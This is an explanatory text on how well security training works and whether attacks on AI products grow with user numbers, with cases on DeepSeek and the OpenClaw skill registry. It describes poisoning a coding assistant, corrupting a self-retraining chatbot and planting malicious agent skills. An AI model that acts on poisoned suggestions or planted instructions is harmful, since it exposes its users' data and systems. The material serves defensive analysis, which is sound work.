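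*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent them imitation phishing emails in eight monthly rounds during 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an error page that did not mention phishing. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either general or specific to the email.

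Trained employees' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, compared with 31% for a notice about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

The employees also had to take a security course every year. Those who had completed it recently did no better than those who had completed it long before. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because every employee had to take the course and a benefit that never faded would produce the same pattern. Such a lasting benefit is unlikely, though, since Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's scores on security tests fell back to their old level within four to five months.

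One reason for the small effect is that employees usually left the training unfinished. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had left one unfinished. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues slightly favour the first explanation, because people who completed a static page did no better than those who didn't. But people who answer every question in an exercise may still differ from those who scroll to the end of a page.

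Two other large studies found little benefit. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Embedded training did not make them more resistant, and may have made some of them more susceptible. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and found that training had no significant effect on clicks. The email again made a clear difference, with click rates of 7% for those that were easy to spot as phishing and 15% for those that were hard to spot.

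### Why some studies are more encouraging

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report a much better result in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They followed over 1,300 employees of 20 related European companies through 2024, and the success rate of simulated phishing attacks halved within six months. Anyone who fell for an email had to finish a short course before returning to normal work. Training was voluntary in the 15-month study by Lain and colleagues, so compulsory training might explain the difference, especially as so few people at UC San Diego Health finished optional training.

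But everyone in the study by Tóth and colleagues was subject to the training. The researchers compared later months with January, before it began, so they couldn't separate its effect from other changes during the year, including changes in the emails themselves. Over the whole study, a message about updating personal information fooled 10.8% of recipients, while one about company insurance fooled 5.5%. A company that sent the first in January and the second in June would see its failure rate roughly halve even if nobody had learned anything.

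The researchers spread 31 different emails over 30 randomly formed groups, which may have partly evened this out. Timing could also have affected the results, because most staff were on leave in July and August and many new employees arrived in May and at the end of the summer. An untrained group that received the same emails in the same months would have controlled for all these problems.

Laboratory experiments have tended to favour training for a different reason, which is that they usually rely on volunteers. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, the volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material, whereas busy employees tend to close the training page.

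Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, asked more narrowly whether people who click and see the training page are more or less likely to click next time. They used records of 19,341 university staff over 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Some people click more than others with or without training, perhaps because their job involves opening documents from strangers, so this gap doesn't show that the training backfired.

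After adjusting for such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects differences between people. Given the raw gap of 11 points, that conclusion fits the lower estimate well but not the higher one. Everyone who clicked also saw a training page, so we can't tell from the records what would have happened without it.

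Pages that explained the trick in terms of emotions or mental shortcuts, or that urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the increase. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email made it slightly larger. People who engaged with the page were more likely to click again than people who dismissed it, possibly because a mistake without consequences had made them bolder.

Training may work mainly as a reminder. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later experiment by Lain, Jost and colleagues, found that delayed training worked as well as training given at the moment of the mistake, and that rewards didn't help. According to Ho and colleagues, trained employees in that experiment did no better than colleagues who were only emailed a warning of consequences if they failed again. If training does work mainly as a reminder, the appliance firm could get much of the benefit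 from an occasional short message.

The appliance firm could not easily tell from its own data whether training works, because its service desk has perhaps a dozen people. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five points.

### Training people who write code

No trial of comparable size seems to have tested secure-coding training against an untrained group. However, a classroom study shows how large the gap between awareness and action can be.

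*Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied 61 undergraduates in a security class, 51 of whom had completed other security coursework. Half distrusted the security of code written by AI, and only 11 trusted it. The researchers then gave students two programming tasks and an AI coding assistant, without revealing that they had poisoned its model to suggest insecure code. In one task, the assistant suggested a form of encryption that leaves patterns in the original data visible. In the other, it suggested a way of running system commands that could let an attacker add their own. Over 95% of students accepted the insecure suggestion.

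The researchers left security out of the instructions because requests for code at work often don't mention it either. Students who would have answered an exam question about security correctly apparently didn't apply what they knew to the code in front of them. Some may have noticed the flaw and ignored it because no real data was at risk, and a developer with a deadline might also ignore a flaw they had noticed.

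Each student later received a report on the flaws in their code. The 21 who answered a second survey had, as a group, become more sceptical of AI-written code. Park and colleagues did not test whether these students later wrote safer code. Half the class had been sceptical from the start and nearly everyone had accepted the insecure code anyway, so more scepticism is little reason to expect better behaviour.

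Capture-the-flag exercises train recognition more directly. Players attack a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text, called the flag. Kakkad and colleagues built two such exercises on data poisoning. In one, the player manipulates a chatbot that learns from its own conversations, much as an outsider might corrupt the appliance firm's model if the firm retrained it on messages from its inbox.

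In a survey of students at Carnegie Mellon University, Kakkad and colleagues found that the exercises engaged students' interest in attacks on machine learning. The survey didn't test whether the students would notice the same weakness in a system of their own. A better test would be to have half the students do the exercise, then a month later show all of them the plan for an email assistant that retrains on its inbox, and count how many in each half object.

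### From inboxes to design decisions

The phishing results apply much more to some of the appliance firm's work than to the rest. Checking drafts, for example, is a lot like reading email. Employees judge each draft quickly, with other things to think about, and an attacker can word a bad draft to look routine. A course probably won't make that check much more reliable.

Deciding what the search tool can open differs from spotting a phishing email because the developer makes the decision once, has days to think about it, and can use a checklist or ask a colleague. Involving more people can make this decision safer, but it makes a phishing attack more likely to succeed, since one careless person may be all the attacker needs. Suppose 20 employees receive an email and each has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If training lowers each person's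 chance by 1.7 percentage points, this falls only to 82%.

A design review may need only one person to notice a flaw. If five people each have a 30% chance of noticing that the search tool opens every record, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If training raises each person's chance to 40%, the chance that everyone misses it falls to 8%. These invented figures assume that people notice flaws independently, but colleagues who took the same course may miss the same ones. The person who notices also has to speak up, and somebody has to listen. The NCSC's advice that leaders should visibly support security is relevant because a developer who expects to annoy the service manager may keep quiet.

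So training designers may still be worthwhile despite the weak results from phishing trials, but there is no good evidence that it works. The students who accepted insecure code also had time to think, but nothing prompted them to think about security. A firm can prompt its designers by including a standard question in every plan, such as "Who can trigger this tool, and whose records can it open?" The NCSC similarly suggests building a security review into each sprint, the short cycle in which many software teams plan and finish a batch of work.

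### Safe defaults or better training?

If training changes behaviour so little, a firm might do better to spend the money on settings that protect people whatever they do. Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with a limited budget may get more from technical measures, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. In the appliance firm's case, a search tool that returns only the sender's record by default works equally well for new, experienced and busy employees, because it doesn't rely on them remembering a course.

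Somebody still has to choose the default. The NCSC doesn't expect every developer to be a security expert, but it does expect them to understand where their decisions affect security. A developer who hasn't recognised that a stranger's email can trigger the search tool has no reason to restrict it. Someone also has to defend the setting later, when a supervisor wants to open up all the records because customers sometimes write from a second address. The default also has no effect on a prototype that bypasses it.

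This reply justifies training a few people well, but not an annual course for everyone. The appliance firm should devote most of its training time to the three or four people who decide about data, access and suppliers, because their decisions protect everybody else. They should practise on the diagram of their own assistant. The service desk may need only ten minutes, mainly on what to do with a draft that looks wrong.

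Ordinary staff can probably help most by reporting problems. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports detected new phishing campaigns quickly, that the company could handle the workload, and that people kept reporting over a long period. One report can warn everyone, so it matters less if most colleagues notice nothing. Rozema and Davis found that reports came before clicks in 36% to 55% of campaigns, but that training did not significantly change how often people reported. The firm would therefore do better to put a report button beside each draft, and have someone read the reports the same day, than to add another hour to the course.

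## Why more users could mean more attacks

If the service desk reports more suspicious drafts this year than last, the appliance firm may be in more danger, or it may just have more customers. To tell which, the firm has to consider the number of attacks separately from the harm they do.

### Attack volume and threat exposure

Attack volume is the number of attack attempts on a system in a given period. Attack success is the share of those attempts that work, and damage per success is the average cost of one that does. Multiplying the three gives threat exposure, the harm to expect from attacks over the period:

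threat exposure = attack volume × attack success × damage per success

The firm's earlier estimate of £5,000 a year for leaked customer records could come from 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of doing £50,000 of damage. If the firm grows from 5,000 customers to 10,000, a leak would expose twice as many records, so the damage would rise to £100,000. If the number of attempts also doubles, the estimate becomes 200 × 0.1% × £100,000, or £20,000 a year, four times the original figure.

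User growth increases both the number of attempts and the loss from each success, because one success exposes every customer. If the search tool can return only one customer's record, a success costs £10 at the same rate per customer, and 200 attempts a year produce an expected loss of £2.

The safest approach is to calculate exposure for each kind of attack and add the results. Suppose a system receives 1,000 crude attempts a year, each with a 0.01% chance of doing £1,000 of damage, and two skilled attempts, each with a 5% chance of doing £50,000 of damage. The crude attempts contribute £100 of exposure and the skilled ones £5,000. Doubling the crude attempts would almost double the attack volume but raise total exposure by about 2%.

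Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, studied attempts to exploit newly found software flaws. When people made a flaw public immediately, attacks reached slightly more of the target systems, but the total number of attempts fell slightly. They attribute the drop to attackers quickly detecting when a firm has a countermeasure in place and giving up.

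### What the official guidance claims

In their 2023 guidelines, the UK National Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that some threats may grow as people come to see AI systems as "high value targets" and as AI makes new automated attacks possible. This differs from the common claim that AI systems attract more attacks as they gain users, since a popular system isn't always a valuable target. For example, a hospital assistant with 50 users that can open every patient's record may be a more valuable target than a weather chatbot with 10 million users that holds nothing worth stealing.

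The guidelines' advice on secure design does not mention user numbers, and neither do the later UK and ETSI rules on threat modelling. Microsoft's *Think Like an Ethical Design Hacker*, a guide for product designers, comes closest to claiming that more users mean more attacks: "As AI systems scale, so do their vulnerabilities." But a system with ten times as many users may run the same code with the same weaknesses, so anyone who makes this claim has to explain how more users would lead to more attacks.

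### How users could lead to attacks

The simplest explanation is that some users are hostile. If one person in 10,000 tries to jailbreak a public chatbot, 1 million users will include 100 such people and 10 million will include 1,000. The number of attacks then grows in proportion to the number of users, provided that new users are as likely to attack as earlier ones. They may be less likely to, since the first people to try a new AI product probably include many who enjoy testing its limits. People who aren't users can also attack some systems. The appliance firm's assistant is used by only a dozen or so service employees, but anyone who can send an email can attack it.

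A larger audience can also make an attack worth the effort of devising it. An attacker who spends three months finding a way to manipulate one assistant will want to use the method on as many people as possible, so a popular assistant is a better target. Economists have studied this route most. Unlike growth in hostile users, it should produce few attacks below a certain audience size and many above it.

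More users also bring more data and connected accounts, which increases the damage from a successful attack and usually the attacker's reward. The effect depends on what users connect as well as how many there are. If customers start to link their bank cards to an assistant, it becomes a better target even if its number of users stays the same.

Well-known systems attract people who aren't after money. A researcher who finds a flaw in a well-known chatbot, or a vandal who makes it swear, gets more attention than they would for doing the same to a little-known product. Researchers who report what they find add to attack volume but help the provider reduce attack success, so exposure may fall.

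Finally, a popular product attracts plug-ins and imitators. Each plug-in adds to the attack surface. Imitators release fake apps under the product's name and steal passwords from people who never reach the real product. The provider can't prevent this by fixing its own software, and the thefts won't appear in its logs.

### When an attack pays for itself

Suppose an attacker has to spend £50,000 to devise an attack on an AI assistant, after which trying it on one more user costs nothing. The attack works on 0.1% of users and earns £20 each time it works. The attacker therefore earns an average of 2p for every user of the assistant, and needs 2.5 million users to recover the cost:

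break-even users = fixed cost ÷ (success rate × earnings per success)

With 1 million users, the attacker would lose £30,000. With 5 million, the attacker would make a profit of £50,000. Changing one figure at a time gives:

| Change to the original case | Users needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 million |
| The attack costs £5,000 to devise | 250,000 |
| It works on 1% of users | 250,000 |
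| It works on 0.01% of users | 25 million |
| Each success earns £200 | 250,000 |
| Each success earns £2 | 25 million |
| Each attempt also costs 1p | 5 million |
| Each attempt also costs 2p | No number is enough |

Small errors in these estimates multiply. If the attack costs half as much to devise as the designer thinks, works twice as often and earns twice as much each time, the break-even point falls to 312,500 users. If all three errors go the other way, it rises to 20 million. Nobody except the criminals is likely to know these figures to within a factor of two, so a provider with 2 million users can't be sure it is below the break-even point.

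The model predicts that the volume of any one attack will jump suddenly as users increase. A provider faces many possible attacks with different costs, so these jumps happen at different numbers of users. For example, three attacks might cost £5,000, £50,000 and £500,000 to devise but be otherwise alike. Only the cheapest would be worthwhile against 1 million users, two against 10 million, and all three against 30 million. The number of profitable kinds of attack would therefore triple while the number of users grew 30-fold.

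Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on how many people it can reach, which may be far more than one product's users. The appliance firm has 5,000 customers and looks much too small to be worth £50,000. But if 1,000 similar firms use the same mail assistant and the same hidden instruction works on all of them, the attacker can reach 5 million customers.

Splitting users between different assistants can make attacks less profitable. Gruber (2008) wondered whether a market split 40/40/20 between Windows, Linux and Macs would stop malware from spreading, or just spread it evenly. In the break-even model, such a split could stop attacks. If 4 million people all use one assistant, the £50,000 attack pays. If they are split 40/40/20 between three assistants that each need a separate attack, the two largest have 1.6 million users each and none of the three is worth attacking.

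### Do attackers need an average profit?

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) asks why so few internet users have an account hijacked when most ignore most security advice. Estimates at the time suggested that fewer than 5% did each year. The usual view that security is only as strong as its weakest link can't explain the low rate, because nearly everyone has a weak link.

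Their explanation is that an attacker who targets people in bulk has to make a profit on average. They calculate the expected gain by multiplying each attacked user's chance of falling for the attack by what the attacker would gain from that user, then adding up the results. They reduce this total by the share of frauds that the service provider stops, and subtract the cost of the attack. The break-even model is a simple case of this calculation, in which all users are identical and the provider stops nothing.

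In one of Florêncio and Herley's examples, 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password. A program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these three things are independent, the program gets into one account for every million people it tries. They add that anyone can think of such an easy attack. If 100 attackers try it, they all get into the same accounts, and each can expect a hundredth of the money.

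This makes the original break-even figure look too low. If ten attackers share the £20 from each victim, each needs the product to have 25 million users to break even. If the provider reverses 95% of the thefts, a lone attacker needs 50 million. But growth can also help attackers, because when a product spreads from enthusiasts to the general public, its new users may be less careful. That would raise the average success rate and lower the break-even point for every attacker.

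Earnings of £20 may also be optimistic. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that getting into an account is much easier than getting money out of it. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief needs "mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits theft more than the supply of passwords does. Herley also cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 for access to 1,000 infected computers. At those prices, an attack that cost $50,000 and worked on 0.1% of users would break even only if the system had about 280 to 500 million users.

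The remaining premise is that attacking additional users costs almost nothing. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, as with phishing emails. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reports that he said at a 2010 workshop that with costs like these "you attack everyone as often as possible". But most types of attack aren't scalable. If a criminal has to research each victim, the cost per victim stays the same however many users there are.

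For those attacks, the share of users worth attacking matters more than their number. Suppose one user in 10,000 is worth the effort, and the criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts. To choose targets, the criminal needs a visible clue that is about 500 times as common among the worthwhile users as among the rest. If the number of users grows tenfold and the share worth attacking stays the same, that requirement does not change. If the new users have little worth stealing, so that only one user in 100,000 is worthwhile, the clue must be about 5,000 times as common, so growth can make a careful criminal's work harder.

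Florêncio and Herley leave out attackers who want revenge, fame or amusement, and those who target one particular victim. Their argument is strong evidence that many technically possible attacks aren't profitable, but a provider can't use it to estimate how many vandals or government spies to expect.

### What happened with Macs

The best-known test of whether more users bring more attacks concerns Apple's Mac computers, which for years had far less malware (harmful software) than Windows. O'Donnell (2008) used game theory in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* to predict when that would change.

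O'Donnell assumed that every computer is worth the same to a criminal, that all Windows users run antivirus software that stops 80% of new malware, and that no Mac users do. If *f* is the share of computers that aren't Macs, an attack on non-Macs infects 0.2*f* of all computers, while an attack on Macs infects 1 − *f*. The two are equal when *f* is five sixths, so criminals should turn to Macs once Macs have a sixth of the market, or about 16.7%.

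Attackers didn't wait for Apple's market share to reach O'Donnell's original threshold. In April 2012, when that share was about 11%, a program called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs, according to Rik Farrow's *Musings* (2012). In an article carried by MacSurfer that month, the journalist Andy Greenberg suggested that antivirus software had improved. The weakest product in a recent test had detected 93% of malware, which lowers O'Donnell's threshold to 6.5%.

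This correction saves the equation but makes it much less useful. The best product in the same test detected 99.7%, which would put the threshold at 0.3%. A detection rate of about 88% would put it at 11%, exactly Apple's market share when Flashback appeared. Depending on the detection rate chosen, the equation can fit almost any date. Greenberg also noted that Apple had passed 6.5% years earlier, so the corrected version predicts the attacks too soon. The market share is uncertain too. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's blog, puts it at just over 5% of computers worldwide in 2011.

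O'Donnell acknowledged to Greenberg that he had left out the cost of switching targets, a cost that might explain the delay. In Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, describes writing malware for another operating system as an investment in new skills and software. Criminals who already had tools and trading partners for Windows had reason to stay with it even after Macs became slightly more attractive in theory.

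The history still supports a weaker version of the argument. According to Securelist, researchers publicly showed in 2007 that the Mac system was full of exploitable flaws, so a lack of flaws doesn't explain the years with few attacks. *As Apple's Mac market share surges, hackers take aim at OS X* (MacDailyNews, 2015) reports that as Apple's share approached 17%, a security company counted 948 new samples of Mac malware in 2015, compared with 180 in the previous five years. More than half of the new samples only forced people to look at advertisements. And the count measures how many programs criminals wrote, which may differ greatly from how many people they attacked.

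An AI provider's market share and its total number of users can have separate effects on attacks. In O'Donnell's model, criminals have limited time and choose the better of two targets, so an assistant that grows tenfold in a market that also grows tenfold does not become more attractive relative to its rivals. In the break-even model, the same growth can make an unprofitable attack profitable. Both effects probably exist, but neither implies that attacks rise in proportion to users.

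### Small systems, cheap attacks and large defenders

A small system can be worth attacking if it holds something valuable. Suppose an investment adviser's assistant serves 200 wealthy families. An attack that costs £50,000 and has a 30% chance of bringing in £200,000 has an expected return of £60,000, so it is profitable on average even with a single target. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argues that an attacker who makes this kind of effort needs value to be visible and concentrated in a few places. The adviser's value is visible because it advertises for rich clients. The designer of a system like this should consider what one successful attack would be worth, because the break-even number of users is not a useful guide to whether it is worth attacking.

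Automation also lowers the fixed cost of devising the original attack. If AI tools cut that cost from £50,000 to £500, the break-even point falls from 2.5 million users to 25,000, and many more companies become profitable to attack. Microsoft's guide similarly says that work which once took deep technical expertise may now take a few keystrokes. Automation may also make more attacks scalable. In 2016, Herley classed emails that draw on research about the victim as non-scalable, but a language model can now do much of that research for pennies.

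Account theft can be cheap even without advanced AI. Overson's conference slides, *Cost vs Value*, put the price of 100,000 attempts to take over accounts at less than $200. Between 0.2% and 2% of attempts succeed, and an account is worth from a couple of dollars to more than $150. Even at the lowest of these figures, the attacker gets 200 accounts worth $400 in total. Most of the cost is for solving the puzzles that websites use to block automated programs, so it rises with the number of attempts. Because so little of the cost is upfront, an attacker hardly needs a minimum number of users to make a profit. The slides don't count the attacker's time or the difficulty of turning accounts into money, so real profits are presumably lower.

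Growth also helps defenders, who can spread their fixed costs over more users. A fraud detection team that costs £500,000 a year works out at 50p per user with 1 million users and 5p with 10 million. A large provider also sees more cases of the same attack at once. Herley notes that scalable attacks are hard to hide, since anything that reaches millions of people alerts both defenders and rival criminals. If an attack reaches one user in 10,000 on its first day, a service with 10 million users has 1,000 cases, while a service with 5,000 users probably has none.

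*Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) attributes the need for better defence to competition. Arce criticises O'Donnell for taking market share as given, and instead lets users choose between two platforms, partly on security. At equilibrium, the ratio of the two market shares equals the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities. A platform with three times its rival's share must therefore be one-ninth as vulnerable. For example, if an attack works 9% of the time on the rival, it must work only 1% of the time on the leader.

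A larger market share could plausibly go with lower vulnerability, since a market leader that lets malware spread will lose customers. The exact rule is much harder to believe. Arce quotes 2016 market shares of about 91% for Windows and 7.5% for Macs, which would make Windows almost 150 times less vulnerable than Macs. People choose computers for price, habit and the programs they run, so a platform can stay popular for years with mediocre security. Large providers can afford better defence, but they haven't necessarily bought it.

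### Total attacks and the risk to each user

Suppose an assistant grows from 1 million to 10 million users while attacks on it rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a year. There are now five times as many attacks, but the rate per user has halved, from one for every 1,000 users to one for every 2,000. A journalist could truthfully report either that attacks have soared or that users are half as likely to face one.

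The provider's security team needs the total number of attacks because it has five times as many to investigate. A user's risk depends on what a successful attack does. If each success harms one person, and the same share of attacks succeed as before, her risk has halved. If instead a success exposes everybody's conversations, and each attempt has a 0.01% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, to 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. Her risk has roughly quadrupled even though there are half as many attacks per user. To bring it back to 10%, the provider has to make each attempt one-fifth as likely to work.

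A provider with several years of records can describe the trend by assuming that the number of attacks grows as a power of the number of users. If the power is 1, attacks per user stay constant as the user base grows. They fall if it is lower and rise if it is higher. In this example the power is about 0.7, because attacks grew fivefold while users grew tenfold, and 10^0.7 is about 5. If the pattern continued, 100 million users would bring 25,000 attacks a year, or one for every 4,000 users. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, especially since a growing provider often gets better at detecting attacks and so counts more of them.

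The rate of attacks per user doesn't necessarily fall as the number of users grows. In Cisco's *Global Threat Report 2Q2011* (2011), companies with 5,001 to 10,000 employees, and those with more than 25,000, encountered significantly more malware per employee than companies of other sizes. Companies between those two groups encountered less, so the rate didn't rise steadily with size. The data are old and concern office computers, but they are a reason to measure the rate instead of assuming that each user is safer when there are more of them.

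### What to do with a growth forecast

Designers can work out how much user growth would change a security decision and schedule a review before the system reaches that point, even though they can't reliably predict attacks from a forecast of user numbers.

The £6,000-a-year control that the appliance firm turned down becomes worthwhile at 6,000 customers if growth increases only the damage from each attack. If attempts also grow in proportion to customers, the expected loss rises with the square of the number of customers and reaches £6,000 at about 5,480 customers. The firm doesn't know which assumption is right, so it should set the review at the lower figure.

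The firm can then use the forecast to estimate when it will reach each threshold. If its customer numbers grow by 4% a month, it will pass 5,480 in a little over two months and 6,000 in just under five. A control that takes three months to buy and install would arrive too late for the lower threshold even if the firm ordered it today. Reviews should therefore happen early enough for the firm to act on them.

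Where there is no such calculation to make, a reasonable rule is to hold a review each time the number of users doubles, so that reviews are more frequent when growth is faster. The firm still needs the scheduled reviews that Sotiropoulos recommends, because attackers' costs can fall even when its customer numbers don't change.

The threshold should also be based on the right count, which may not be the number of users. If the appliance firm buys a competitor and imports 20,000 customer records, a leak becomes five times as damaging, even though the same dozen employees use the assistant. If the firm licenses the assistant to other shops, an attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it at all of them. The firm might therefore set separate thresholds for records held, emails received and businesses using the software. It should also count suspicious emails from launch so that it can tell later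 whether the rate has risen.

Some decisions shouldn't wait for a threshold. If its customer base grows 4% a month, the firm would have more than 50,000 customers in five years, and a leak of every record would cost over £500,000 at £10 each. If the designer decides now to limit the assistant to opening one customer's record at a time, and to have the firm delete records it no longer needs, the damage from one successful email won't grow with the customer list.

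## What the record of deployed AI systems shows about users and attacks

The appliance firm can count its customers and its suspicious emails from the day of launch. For famous AI products, traffic companies estimate the number of users and security firms count the attacks, usually over different periods and for different purposes.

A convincing test of whether user growth brings attacks needs counts of users and attacks over the same period, a comparison system, and a consistent way of detecting attacks. In the earlier example, an assistant's users grew tenfold while attacks on it rose fivefold. Suppose this happened over a year in which attacks on a rival with a steady number of users doubled, perhaps because criminals had a new tool. That leaves a 2.5-fold increase that user growth could explain. If the provider also switched during the year to a new detector that catches twice as many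 attacks as the old one, the remaining increase falls to 1.25-fold.

Researchers can hold detection constant with a honeypot, a decoy server that records everyone who tries to break in. A decoy has no users, so researchers can use it to measure attackers' interest in AI servers generally, but not whether one product's growth attracted them. AI companies' reports on abusive accounts cover real users, but the totals can rise just because a company hires more investigators. Similarly, counts of malicious files on model-sharing sites can rise just because the scanner improves.

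### DeepSeek's sudden fame

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek launched a phone app around 10 January 2025 and released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January. Similarweb's *DeepSeek Explodes on the AI Scene, Challenging ChatGPT* estimates that visits to DeepSeek's website rose from about 300,000 a day in December to 6.2 million on 24 January. TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long* reports, also from Similarweb data, that daily visits peaked at 49 million on 28 January. By 9 February, people had downloaded the app 110 million times, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch*.

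Two Chinese security firms published dated records of denial-of-service attacks on DeepSeek. XLab gave its findings to a state-run newspaper, which reported them in Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). The other record is NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025). Set beside the traffic estimates, they look like this:

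| Date | Visits that day | Attacks seen by XLab | Attacks seen by NSFOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2024 | 1 million | None reported | None reported |
| 3, 4, 6, 7 and 13 January 2025 | No estimate | Suspected floods of web requests | None reported |
| 20 January | No estimate | Reflection attacks | One wave |
| 25 January | 8.2 million | Reflection attacks | Two waves |
| 28 January | 49 million | A surge, mostly of requests that imitate ordinary users | Two waves |
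| 30 January | 34.1 million | Botnets join in | None reported |

In a reflection attack, the attacker sends requests to other people's servers and forges the target's address as the sender's, so the replies flood the target. A botnet is a network of infected devices that an attacker controls remotely.

The earliest attacks came before the app and R1 were released and before most users arrived. Visits had already tripled between Christmas Day and 29 December, so growth may still have attracted the first attackers. But 1 million visits a day was only about a hundredth of ChatGPT's traffic, so news of a promising newcomer probably attracted them more than the number of users did.

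Between 25 and 28 January, visits grew sixfold. XLab saw attacks surge, while NSFOCUS counted two waves on each of those days. Both could be right, because NSFOCUS watched particular internet addresses and counted each wave as one, whatever its size. A test of the link between users and attacks would therefore give different results depending on which firm's data it used.

On 30 January, XLab saw more than 100 times as many attack commands against DeepSeek as on 28 January, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). Visits had fallen by 30% in those two days. This is weak evidence against a link between user numbers and attacks, because attackers may have needed time to hire help. Much of the hundredfold jump could also reflect a change of method, since botnets work by receiving commands and XLab first saw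 them in these attacks on 30 January.

XLab identified the botnets as HailBot and RapperBot, which attack for paying customers. Each hits more than 100 targets on an average day. Most of those targets can't have just become world famous, so this kind of attack doesn't require sudden popularity.

DeepSeek blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" when it limited new registrations, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* reports that the company did not specify the kind of attack. DeepSeek was receiving eight times as many visits as four days earlier, so some of the trouble may have been ordinary overload. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a surge of new users from an attack that imitates one.

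All the parties had some reason to emphasise the attacks. An attack is a less embarrassing explanation for DeepSeek than too few servers. NSFOCUS sells protection against denial of service. Global Times presented the episode as part of a foreign campaign against Chinese technology, and reported that every address used for guessing passwords was in the United States. But half of those addresses were exits from virtual private networks, which hide a user's real location.

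ChatGPT had 19 times as many visits as DeepSeek on 24 January, so if attacks were proportional to users, it should have received about 19 times as many attacks. Neither security firm gave a figure for attacks on ChatGPT.

An August 2024 attack on Steam and Perfect World, the platforms that distributed the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, offers a partial comparison outside AI. In APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025), XLab reports that a botnet struck hundreds of servers in 13 regions and timed its floods for peak gaming hours in different time zones. User numbers plainly mattered to the timing, since an attacker who wants to disrupt play affects more people at busy times. The case also suggests that sudden popularity can attract this kind of attack whether or not the product uses AI. But both cases are well known because somebody attacked a famous product. A fair test would also include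 products that became famous and were not attacked.

### The database that anyone could open

DeepSeek's fame also led the cloud security company Wiz to examine its public systems. Within minutes, Wiz found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's services. DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz reported it.

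The logs went back to 6 January, two weeks before R1's release. That doesn't prove the database was open all that time, but the missing password was a flaw whether the site had 300,000 visits a day or 49 million. Growth led outsiders to look for the flaw and increased the number of private chats they could have read. A criminal could have found the database by the same simple method, so DeepSeek was lucky if Wiz found it first.

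Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025) overstates the size of the leak when it describes the data as belonging to "over one million users". Wiz had counted log entries, and one person can generate many. If each user generated 20 entries, a million entries would represent 50,000 people.

### OpenClaw's marketplace

The open-source agent OpenClaw became hugely popular in early 2026. Its users can add skills from a public registry called ClawHub. Skills are mostly written instructions that tell the agent how to do a task. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that the registry grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, 91 days later.

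Criminals were publishing malicious skills before most of that growth. In late January, the company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. Of these, 335 belonged to a campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc, which presented a program that steals passwords from Macs as a prerequisite for users to install. By 5 February, another security team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

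The number of malicious skills is a poor measure of how many people were attacking OpenClaw. Without ClawHavoc, Koi's count would have been six. One criminal who uploads another 500 copies can make attacks appear to rise sharply, even if there are no new attackers.

The weakness was there from the start. Anyone with a text file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, which did not verify their identity. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, and inflated their own download counts and ratings to appear above the real ones. The same lax rules would hardly have been worth exploiting if OpenClaw had only 50 users.

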